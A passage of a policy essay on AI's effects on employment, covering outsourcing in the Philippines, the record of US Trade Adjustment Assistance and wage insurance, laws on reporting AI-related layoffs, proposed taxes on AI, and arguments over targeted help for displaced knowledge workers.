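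National averages also hide the risk to industries that depend on a few exposed tasks. Cucio and Hennig estimate that a third of Filipino workers are highly exposed, but that AI would help about 60% of these more than it would replace them. The rest, 14% of the workforce, could lose their jobs to AI, including call-centre agents. The outsourcing industry employs only about 3% of Filipino workers, so excluding it would barely change the national figure. But its revenue is nearly as large as the money that Filipinos abroad send home.

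Exposure to automation has been a poor predictor of job losses here. In 2017 an International Labour Organization study estimated that 89% of Philippine outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation, and the industry has since added about 700,000 jobs. An effect may now be starting to appear in hiring. Georgieva cites IMF research showing that demand for workers in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific has fallen by about 10%, although she sees no effect on total employment so far.

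People who lose these jobs have little unemployment insurance. The Philippine social security system pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months. India's main unemployment benefit pays half of wages for up to 90 days, and its wage ceiling has long excluded most software engineers. Many of these workers support parents and siblings, so one lost salary can affect several people.

The larger loss may be a route into the middle class. The Philippines produces about 850,000 graduates a year, and call centres give many of them a first formal job. The Manila Times points out that the industry's plan to move people into more skilled work assumes they already work in it. Countries that hoped to copy India and the Philippines could lose this route before they have built an industry. Their exposure would stay low and there would be no layoffs to count, because the jobs would never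 have arrived.

AI could also bring poorer countries large benefits, such as medical advice in places without a doctor. But China Daily's *AI impacts on developing nations gauged* (2026) reports that, according to the World Bank, developing countries face higher barriers to these benefits and lower risks to jobs.

### Would robots bring factories home?

Automating manual work could harm poorer countries in a similar way. If a robot in Ohio can sew a shirt as cheaply as a worker in Bangladesh, companies have less reason to put the factory in Bangladesh. The evidence for this is mixed.

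Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler found that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered growth in Mexico's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Total Mexican employment didn't fall, because gains elsewhere offset losses in areas whose jobs were easy to automate. In a study of many countries, Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that as rich countries installed robots, they bought more from poorer ones. The robots made their factories larger, so the factories needed more parts and materials from abroad.

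Adidas tried to bring shoemaking back with highly automated factories in Germany and the United States. It announced their closure in 2019, within about three years of opening the first, and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia.

A company can replace a call centre with software without the construction, equipment and nearby suppliers it needs when it moves a factory back to its own country. Factory robots can also raise demand for imported parts, while software that answers the phone creates almost no demand for imports from the Philippines. If AI becomes reliable enough for this work, the losses could therefore come faster than those from factory robots, with less trade to offset them.

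## Whether knowledge workers need policies of their own

Call-centre agents in Manila have little to fall back on if AI takes their jobs. American office workers live in a much richer country, but the US government designed its best-known scheme for displaced workers with factories in mind. That scheme reached few of the people it was meant for, and the reasons matter in deciding whether office workers should have their own scheme.

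### What displaced factory workers received

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave money and training to Americans who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress created it in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and argued that workers hurt by imports should not bear the full cost. Workers who could show that imports were the major cause of their job loss could receive up to 75% of their old wage for a year, including ordinary unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks of payments if they retrained.

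Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials approved none of the 26 applications for trade adjustment aid in the program's first six years, because the law set a strict test. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. After that, approval depended heavily on who was in power. Officials approved 81% of applications in 1980 but less than 15% in 1981 and 1982, after Ronald Reagan became president.

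Service workers could not qualify until 2009, when Congress also extended the payments to up to two and a half years for people in training. About 280,000 workers qualified in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980. By comparison, the United States lost about 6 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2016. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, so it now supports only people who qualified earlier. The Trump administration has proposed ending it.

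Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered workers who lost their jobs to imports and, later, those whose companies moved their jobs abroad. It did not cover workers replaced by machines, such as a welder whose job went to a robot.

### Whether the help worked

For years the evidence suggested that TAA did little good. In 2012 the research company Mathematica compared participants with similar people on ordinary unemployment insurance and found only small effects on whether they were working or studying. But the people in the study lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and Mathematica followed them for only four years. Many participants finished their courses during a deep recession, while people who had skipped training could look for work before it began.

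Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, used a fairer comparison. Government investigators decided whether trade had caused each layoff, and some were stricter than others. Because investigators were assigned almost at random, similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions by chance. Hyman used census records to follow about 300,000 displaced workers, some whose layoffs were attributed to trade and some whose were not.

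Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. The yearly advantage shrank and disappeared after ten years, probably because the skills went out of date. Most of the courses were short and vocational.

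The government spent about $50,000 on each trainee over two years, with $10,000 a year going to the course and $15,000 a year to extended benefits. The gain in earnings was about as large as this cost, and Hyman puts the yearly return at between 0% and 9.1%. The true return may be higher, because the estimate includes some approved workers who never took up the help. In areas with high unemployment, TAA also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. But these trainees could move into work that still needed people, whereas an accountant who retrained as a paralegal might find that AI had reached that job too.

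TAA also offered wage insurance, which tops up people's pay after they take a lower-paid job, when unemployment insurance would have stopped. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. A machinist whose pay fell from $50,000 to $38,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

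Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who could claim wage insurance went back to work sooner and earned more over the long run, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The economists calculate that the scheme paid for itself even on conservative assumptions. *Wage Insurance* (2024), their summary for the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics, adds that the rise in employment came in the first two years after the job loss. These are the best results for any part of TAA, but they come from older workers displaced by trade, and nobody has tested wage insurance on people who lost office jobs to AI.

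### Counting the jobs that AI takes

A government can't compensate people for losing work to AI unless it knows who they are. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws already require larger American employers to give notice of mass layoffs, usually 60 days ahead. Several states have added questions about AI, and two senators, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Josh Hawley, want a national count. The table draws on Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) and on local and legal sources for New York and California.

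| Measure | What employers would report | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Warner and Hawley) | AI-related layoffs, to the Department of Labor, for a public report | In the Senate since 2025 and the House since June 2026; not law |
| New York's layoff notices | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | AI's effect on hiring and business practices, every year, from firms with more than 50 employees | Passed the legislature in June 2026; supporters were still asking the governor to sign it in August |
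| California's SB 951 | Whether AI caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |

The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describe the New York act. California's law does not change the size of layoff covered, the notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

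New York's experience is discouraging. In the year after the state added its question, no employer cited AI in a notice. Over roughly the same period, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted large numbers of announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI. The count was 142,393 from January to November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Employers may like to mention AI to investors but prefer to leave it off an official form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, expects the question to achieve little until the state explains what counts and whether employers have to answer.

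Even honest notices would leave out most of the losses that economists have measured so far, because American firms have reduced junior office jobs mainly by hiring fewer people. New York's yearly reports would include more of these losses, because they would cover hiring. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House bill, says it would also provide data on hiring. In July, a Republican and a Democratic senator also called for better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

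### Longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance

Members of Congress introduced a series of bills in 2026, many built around training, to help people who lose work to AI, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). None had become law by early December. When a new Congress begins in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed.

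The broadest of these bills, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, and three Democratic colleagues. It would make every state pay unemployment benefits for at least 26 weeks. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that people could claim for 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. The bill also provides for "transition wages" during retraining and a jobseeker allowance. Such allowances usually go to people without the work record that unemployment insurance requires, so this one could reach graduates who can't find a first job.

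AI could do great harm to office workers without raising national unemployment to 8.5%. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) count 6.1 million Americans who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to change jobs. If all of them lost their jobs and found no others, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0%, its level in November 2026, to about 7.6%. Extended unemployment benefits normally depend on each state's rate, so a few states might reach 8.5%, but most of these workers would not get the extra weeks of benefits.

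Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a different bill in September. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund that the companies gaining most from AI would pay into. The money would go to job training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. The presidents of the Teamsters, a union with many truck drivers and warehouse workers, and of the American Federation of Teachers support the bill, according to Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Paid work that leads to a qualification is one of the few ideas in Congress that would help people who have lost the chance of a first job, though firms might take the money for recruits they would have hired anyway.

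Wyden's bill does not include wage insurance, despite the evidence for it. One difficulty with insuring professionals' wages is the size of their salaries. Kinder, in *The messy middle*, describes a woman of nearly 50 who earned about $200,000 as a senior official at the American foreign aid agency until the government dismantled it. The most realistic job she has found is teaching, at about $80,000. Under TAA's rules she would get nothing, because the new job pays more than $50,000. Replacing half of her lost pay for two years would cost $120,000, 12 times TAA's maximum. She would pay more tax than a machinist once she was back at work, so a generous scheme might still recover much of its cost. But it might also pay large sums to people who would have taken the lower-paid job without it.

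### Taxes on robots, computing and AI use

An employer who pays a clerk $50,000 also owes about $3,800 in payroll tax, and the clerk owes the same amount plus income tax. None of these taxes apply if the employer spends the $50,000 on software that does the clerk's work. Supporters of a robot tax want to remove this advantage by taxing automated work about as heavily as human work.

AI has prompted newer versions of the idea. A compute tax would fall on the chips and data centres that run AI. A token tax would fall on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, which AI companies already count to bill customers. *Position* (2026) supports token taxes, arguing that they track how much people use AI, are easy to audit and are unlikely to slow innovation.

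Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, judge taxes on AI by whether they fall on consumers or on production. They accept a token tax on a household's chatbot, because it works like a sales tax, but reject one on businesses. If a furniture maker used AI to plan deliveries and a shop used it to sell the chairs, the government would tax the same chair twice. They also oppose robot and compute taxes for now, because these would discourage investment that makes the economy more productive. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which would gain if governments did not tax computing, but he and Lockwood would tax the company's services when consumers buy them.

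In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prefer to raise revenue through a broad tax on consumption. In their model, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the wealth people already have. If a tax adds 25% to every price, everyone's wages and savings buy 20% less. The tax doesn't change the return on saving and investing, because it takes the same share of what people buy this year and in ten years' time. Owners of AI companies would pay the tax when they spend their gains.

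*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a consumption tax narrows the income gap if governments spend the proceeds on a universal basic income, and widens it if they spend them on investment or subsidies for AI.

A consumption tax would fail if AI systems ever ran companies by themselves and reinvested almost everything, because people would consume little of what those companies produced. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. A higher tax now would leave less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%.

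Governments might have reason to tax AI much sooner than that. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. The tax would slow the fall in their pay, giving them less reason to leave. Few other proposals rest on reasoning specific to knowledge workers. But governments would find it hard to tell when enough office workers were considering such a move, and so far Americans have not moved into physical jobs in large numbers.

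Congress has not taxed robots, computing or tokens. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. South Korea may have come closest to one when it decided the same year to reduce its tax break for investment in automation.

### Shares in AI profits

Governments could also own part of the companies that gain. Korinek and Lockwood recommend preparing for this before AI displaces many people. A sovereign wealth fund, or public investment fund, that held shares in AI companies would earn more if AI succeeded and little if it stalled. Under a windfall clause, an AI company would promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Universal basic capital would spread ownership of AI companies among citizens. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz's proposal that AI companies pay a tax in shares.

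Payments from public ownership of AI companies would be small at first. If the public owned a tenth of companies worth $5 trillion and received 5% a year on its shares, it would get $25 billion a year, or about $75 per American. Public ownership makes sense as insurance against a future in which most income goes to owners, but it would do little for a clerk who loses a job in 2027.

Anthropic included several of these ideas in a menu of proposals in October 2025, after bringing economists and policymakers together in Washington. The proposals were matched to how fast AI might change the economy. Windfall Trust places retraining, tax reform and faster construction of AI infrastructure at the conventional end. For moderate disruption, the menu adds help modelled on TAA for displaced workers. For rapid change, it adds a sovereign wealth fund, value-added taxes and new sources of government revenue.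 The ideas were collected for discussion, and Anthropic did not recommend all of them. Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind suggested adding better unemployment insurance, tax credits for low earners and rewards for contributions outside paid work.

Tying policies to the speed of change avoids spending heavily on a crisis that may never come, but it assumes that governments will see the crisis in time. In a model by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell, automation has little effect until machines can do most of the tasks in a chain, then a large effect. If AI follows this pattern, a government that waits for moderate disruption before setting up its version of TAA could miss that stage.

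### Reasons for separate help

Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, expects a long and difficult period in which AI takes many desirable office jobs while most physical work still needs people. By her estimate, the United States lost about 8 million manufacturing jobs over three decades. Professional and managerial jobs are now the largest occupational group, so more people are at risk. They could also lose a larger share of their income. Someone who went from $250,000 to $50,000 would lose 80%, while a factory worker who went from $60,000 to $35,000 would lose 42%.

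Evidence on displaced workers supports part of this argument. Hamilton Project (2023) reports that people who lose a job after many years with one employer typically earn 15–25% less each year for the rest of their careers, a total loss of about $220,000. The losses are larger for people who had earned more or who have to change industry or occupation. These workers mostly lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, but a lawyer whose specialism disappeared would fit the description of those who lose most.

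Education debt adds to the loss, because a graduate may have borrowed heavily for a qualification that no longer leads to a job. This is a weaker reason for special treatment than it seems, because the federal government already offers student loan repayment plans that depend on income, while a taxi driver who borrowed to buy a car has no such plan.

The loss of junior posts is harder to address through existing schemes, because unemployment insurance, TAA and wage insurance are all for people who have already had a job. Kinder describes a law firm that keeps its partners and cuts most of its junior staff, so the people who would have become partners never start. Similarly, in a model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo that Windfall Trust summarises, on-the-job training breaks down if a person working with AI adds too little to what AI can do alone. An individual firm has little reason to prevent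 this, because a trained junior can leave for a competitor. Public money for training posts would therefore help people in office careers more than another year of unemployment benefits would.

The speed of AI adoption is another argument for acting early. The government took seven years to approve its first TAA application, while chatbots reached offices within months. In November 2026, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued that uncertainty about AI does not justify delaying policies that could help workers today. That is a good reason to prepare, but it applies to manual workers too, since robotaxis could displace drivers faster than Congress acts.

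### A tax system that depends on salaries

About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total. Individual income taxes bring in another 49%, and only about a fifth of that comes from business and investment income. Income tax rates rise with pay, so the government loses more when a dollar is cut from a high salary than from a low one.

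Suppose one professional's pay falls from $200,000 to $60,000, and five factory workers' pay falls from $60,000 to $32,000 each. Both losses total $140,000. Under the 2025 rules for single people, federal income and payroll tax would fall by about $50,000 for the professional and $38,000 for the factory workers combined. If employers kept the whole $140,000 as taxable profit, the 21% corporation tax would recover about $29,000 in each case, leaving net federal revenue losses of about $21,000 and $9,000. Displacement among professionals could therefore reduce federal revenue more than twice as much as the same loss of pay among factory workers.

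ITIF (2026) replies that revenue is in little danger. It estimates that if labour's share of income fell from 57% to 52% in a single year, federal revenue would fall only slightly below its previous level of about $4.7 trillion, and growth would restore it a year later. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of about 0.1 percentage points a year. ITIF is probably right that revenue won't collapse soon. But pensions and health care cost more each year, so a government that collects only as much as before still falls short. In ITIF's example, revenue would have been about $4.9 trillion if labour's share had not fallen, or about $200 billion more.

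All of this is a reason to tax differently, but not to give professionals special benefits, because the government could use the new revenue to help anyone.

### Reasons against

Many knowledge workers could cope without their own policies. Manning and colleagues looked at the savings, age, skills and local job opportunities of the 37.1 million Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. About 26.5 million, or 70%, work in jobs whose holders are on average well placed to change jobs. The 6.1 million who are badly placed are mostly in clerical and administrative work, and 86% of them are women. A benefit for all displaced knowledge workers would go mostly to people who need it less than these clerks do.

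The cause of a job loss is also hard to prove. Hyman's study worked only because different investigators decided similar TAA applications differently, and AI would make their job harder. Imports leave customs records, but a firm that hires fewer analysts may not know how much AI influenced that decision. The Century Foundation has proposed extending TAA to automation by combining an official list of affected occupations with information about each layoff, which would be quicker than investigating every case from scratch. But exposure to AI doesn't reliably predict harm, so a list based on it could include radiologists even when they are in short supply.

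A scheme for people who lose work to AI would also cover manual workers such as taxi drivers, who are losing fares to AI-driven robotaxis and would have an equal claim. Limiting it to office workers would be hard to defend, particularly as people who lost factory jobs to robots never had a scheme of their own.

The alternative is to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to trade unions, calls for a safety net of this kind. Ordinary unemployment insurance now replaces little of a professional's pay. In a state that pays half of previous wages up to $600 a week, someone who earned $50,000 a year gets about $480 a week, or half their pay, while someone who earned $200,000 gets $600, or about 16%. Raising the maximum would help professionals without a separate scheme, and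 Wyden's bill would stop states from setting it below a certain level.

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, EPI's Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that American pay stagnated after 1979 because unions declined, the minimum wage lost value and governments tolerated high unemployment. They say employers with too much power use new technology to keep more of what a firm earns. They point to the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet ordinary workers' pay rose because unemployment was low. They conclude that almost no labour policy aimed specifically at AI would do much good, and instead recommend stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment.

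Bivens and Zipperer distrust policies about particular technologies, and they use hiring software to explain why. In the mid-2010s, such software often rejected applicants who had been out of work for more than six months, and some people wanted to ban this. Bivens and Zipperer argue that a ban would have given some jobs to the long-term unemployed at the expense of other unemployed people. There were too few jobs, and only more spending in the economy would have created more.

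EPI still holds this view. It has since warned that AI rules will fall short unless governments also restore labour rights and maintain full employment, and its staff repeated the argument at an event in May (EPI, 2026). The argument explains well how a country divides the gains from technology, but less well why particular groups lose even in good years. American towns with more robots lost jobs over a period that included the boom of the late 1990s, and the number of office jobs held by young people has been falling while unemployment is about 4%.

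Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI will affect workers unevenly, and it calls for targeted policies that governments can adjust instead of sweeping intervention. Kinder argues that a universal payment large enough to replace a consultant's salary would leave few people willing to clean hospital floors, while a smaller one would not make up for what the consultant lost. A modest payment could still keep people out of poverty, however.

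A general system that pays anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, can work alongside extra help for groups that evidence shows are struggling. On present evidence, those groups would be clerks with few savings and young people without a first job. Most senior professionals would not qualify for the extra help.

### Steering AI towards new tasks

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, want governments to influence which AI tools companies build, rather than only compensate workers after they lose out. They divide new technologies into five kinds: those that make workers more productive at what they already do, those that make machines more productive at what they already do, those that automate tasks, expertise-levelling tools that let less skilled people do skilled work, and those that create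 new tasks needing human expertise. They argue that only the last kind clearly benefits workers.

The United States had 161,000 aircraft maintenance technicians in 2024, who earned a median of $79,000. An airline could buy a system with cameras and sensors that tells an untrained person which part to check and which screw to turn. Maintenance would become cheaper, and the technicians' training would lose its value. The airline could instead buy a tool that analyses a technician's photographs and test results, suggests what to test next and helps with practice on difficult cases. Technicians would still need training to use it and could take on harder repairs.

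Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies build too few tools of the second kind, partly because they expect to earn more from automation and partly because many AI researchers see surpassing humans as the field's main goal. The nine policy directions they discuss include investment in AI for health care and education, tax rules that favour machines less, legal protection for workers' expertise and looser licensing rules. Their other examples include electricians, cleaners, teachers and patent examiners, so the approach would help both manual and knowledge workers.

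Governments could favor AI tools that help workers over tools that replace them, but the two are hard to tell apart in advance. Software that helps a technician today also records how technicians solve problems, and a company could later use the records to automate the work. Governments can more easily influence AI in schools and hospitals, where they pay much of the bill, than in law firms or banks. If AI becomes able to do new tasks as soon as they appear, the policy would only delay losses.

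### Would educated workers get help sooner?

Kinder expects politicians to respond much faster to displaced professionals than they did to displaced factory workers. Many of those factory workers lived in towns that politicians rarely visited. Displaced consultants and lawyers would be politicians' neighbours, donors and children, and they know how to organise. She cites no polls to support this prediction.

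Knowledge workers may have more political influence than manual workers, since people with degrees are more likely to vote. After the 2024 presidential election, about 77% of American citizens with a bachelor's degree told the Census Bureau that they had voted, compared with about 53% of those who had only finished high school. Evidence that politicians favour the well-off is limited. The political scientists Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien looked at 185 policy questions on which rich and middle-income Americans disagreed, and found that the rich got their way on 53% of them.

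The people who have lost most so far are mostly in their early twenties, not the influential professionals Kinder describes. Fewer than half of citizens aged 18–24 voted in 2024, compared with about three-quarters of those aged 65 or over. Young workers' parents may vote with their children's interests in mind, but a graduate taking a worse job is less visible than a factory closing.

Brookings averages several polls and finds that about three-quarters of adults fear that AI will eliminate jobs. It also notes that Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to work in exposed occupations, which could turn help for office workers into a partisan issue. There are signs of this in Congress, where all the sponsors of Wyden's bill for longer benefits are Democrats, although the bill to count AI layoffs has sponsors from both parties.

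Factory workers also had a source of influence that office workers lack. Leibenluft shows that Congress created or expanded TAA in 1962, 1974 and 2002 alongside laws that gave presidents more power to make trade deals. Presidents needed votes for those laws, so members of Congress could ask for help for workers in return. AI companies don't need a vote in Congress to release better models, so supporters of displaced office workers would have to win new spending without that bargaining power, against wealthy opponents. Kinder notes that Google co-founder Sergey Brin has put tens of millions of dollars into fighting a proposed tax on billionaires in California.
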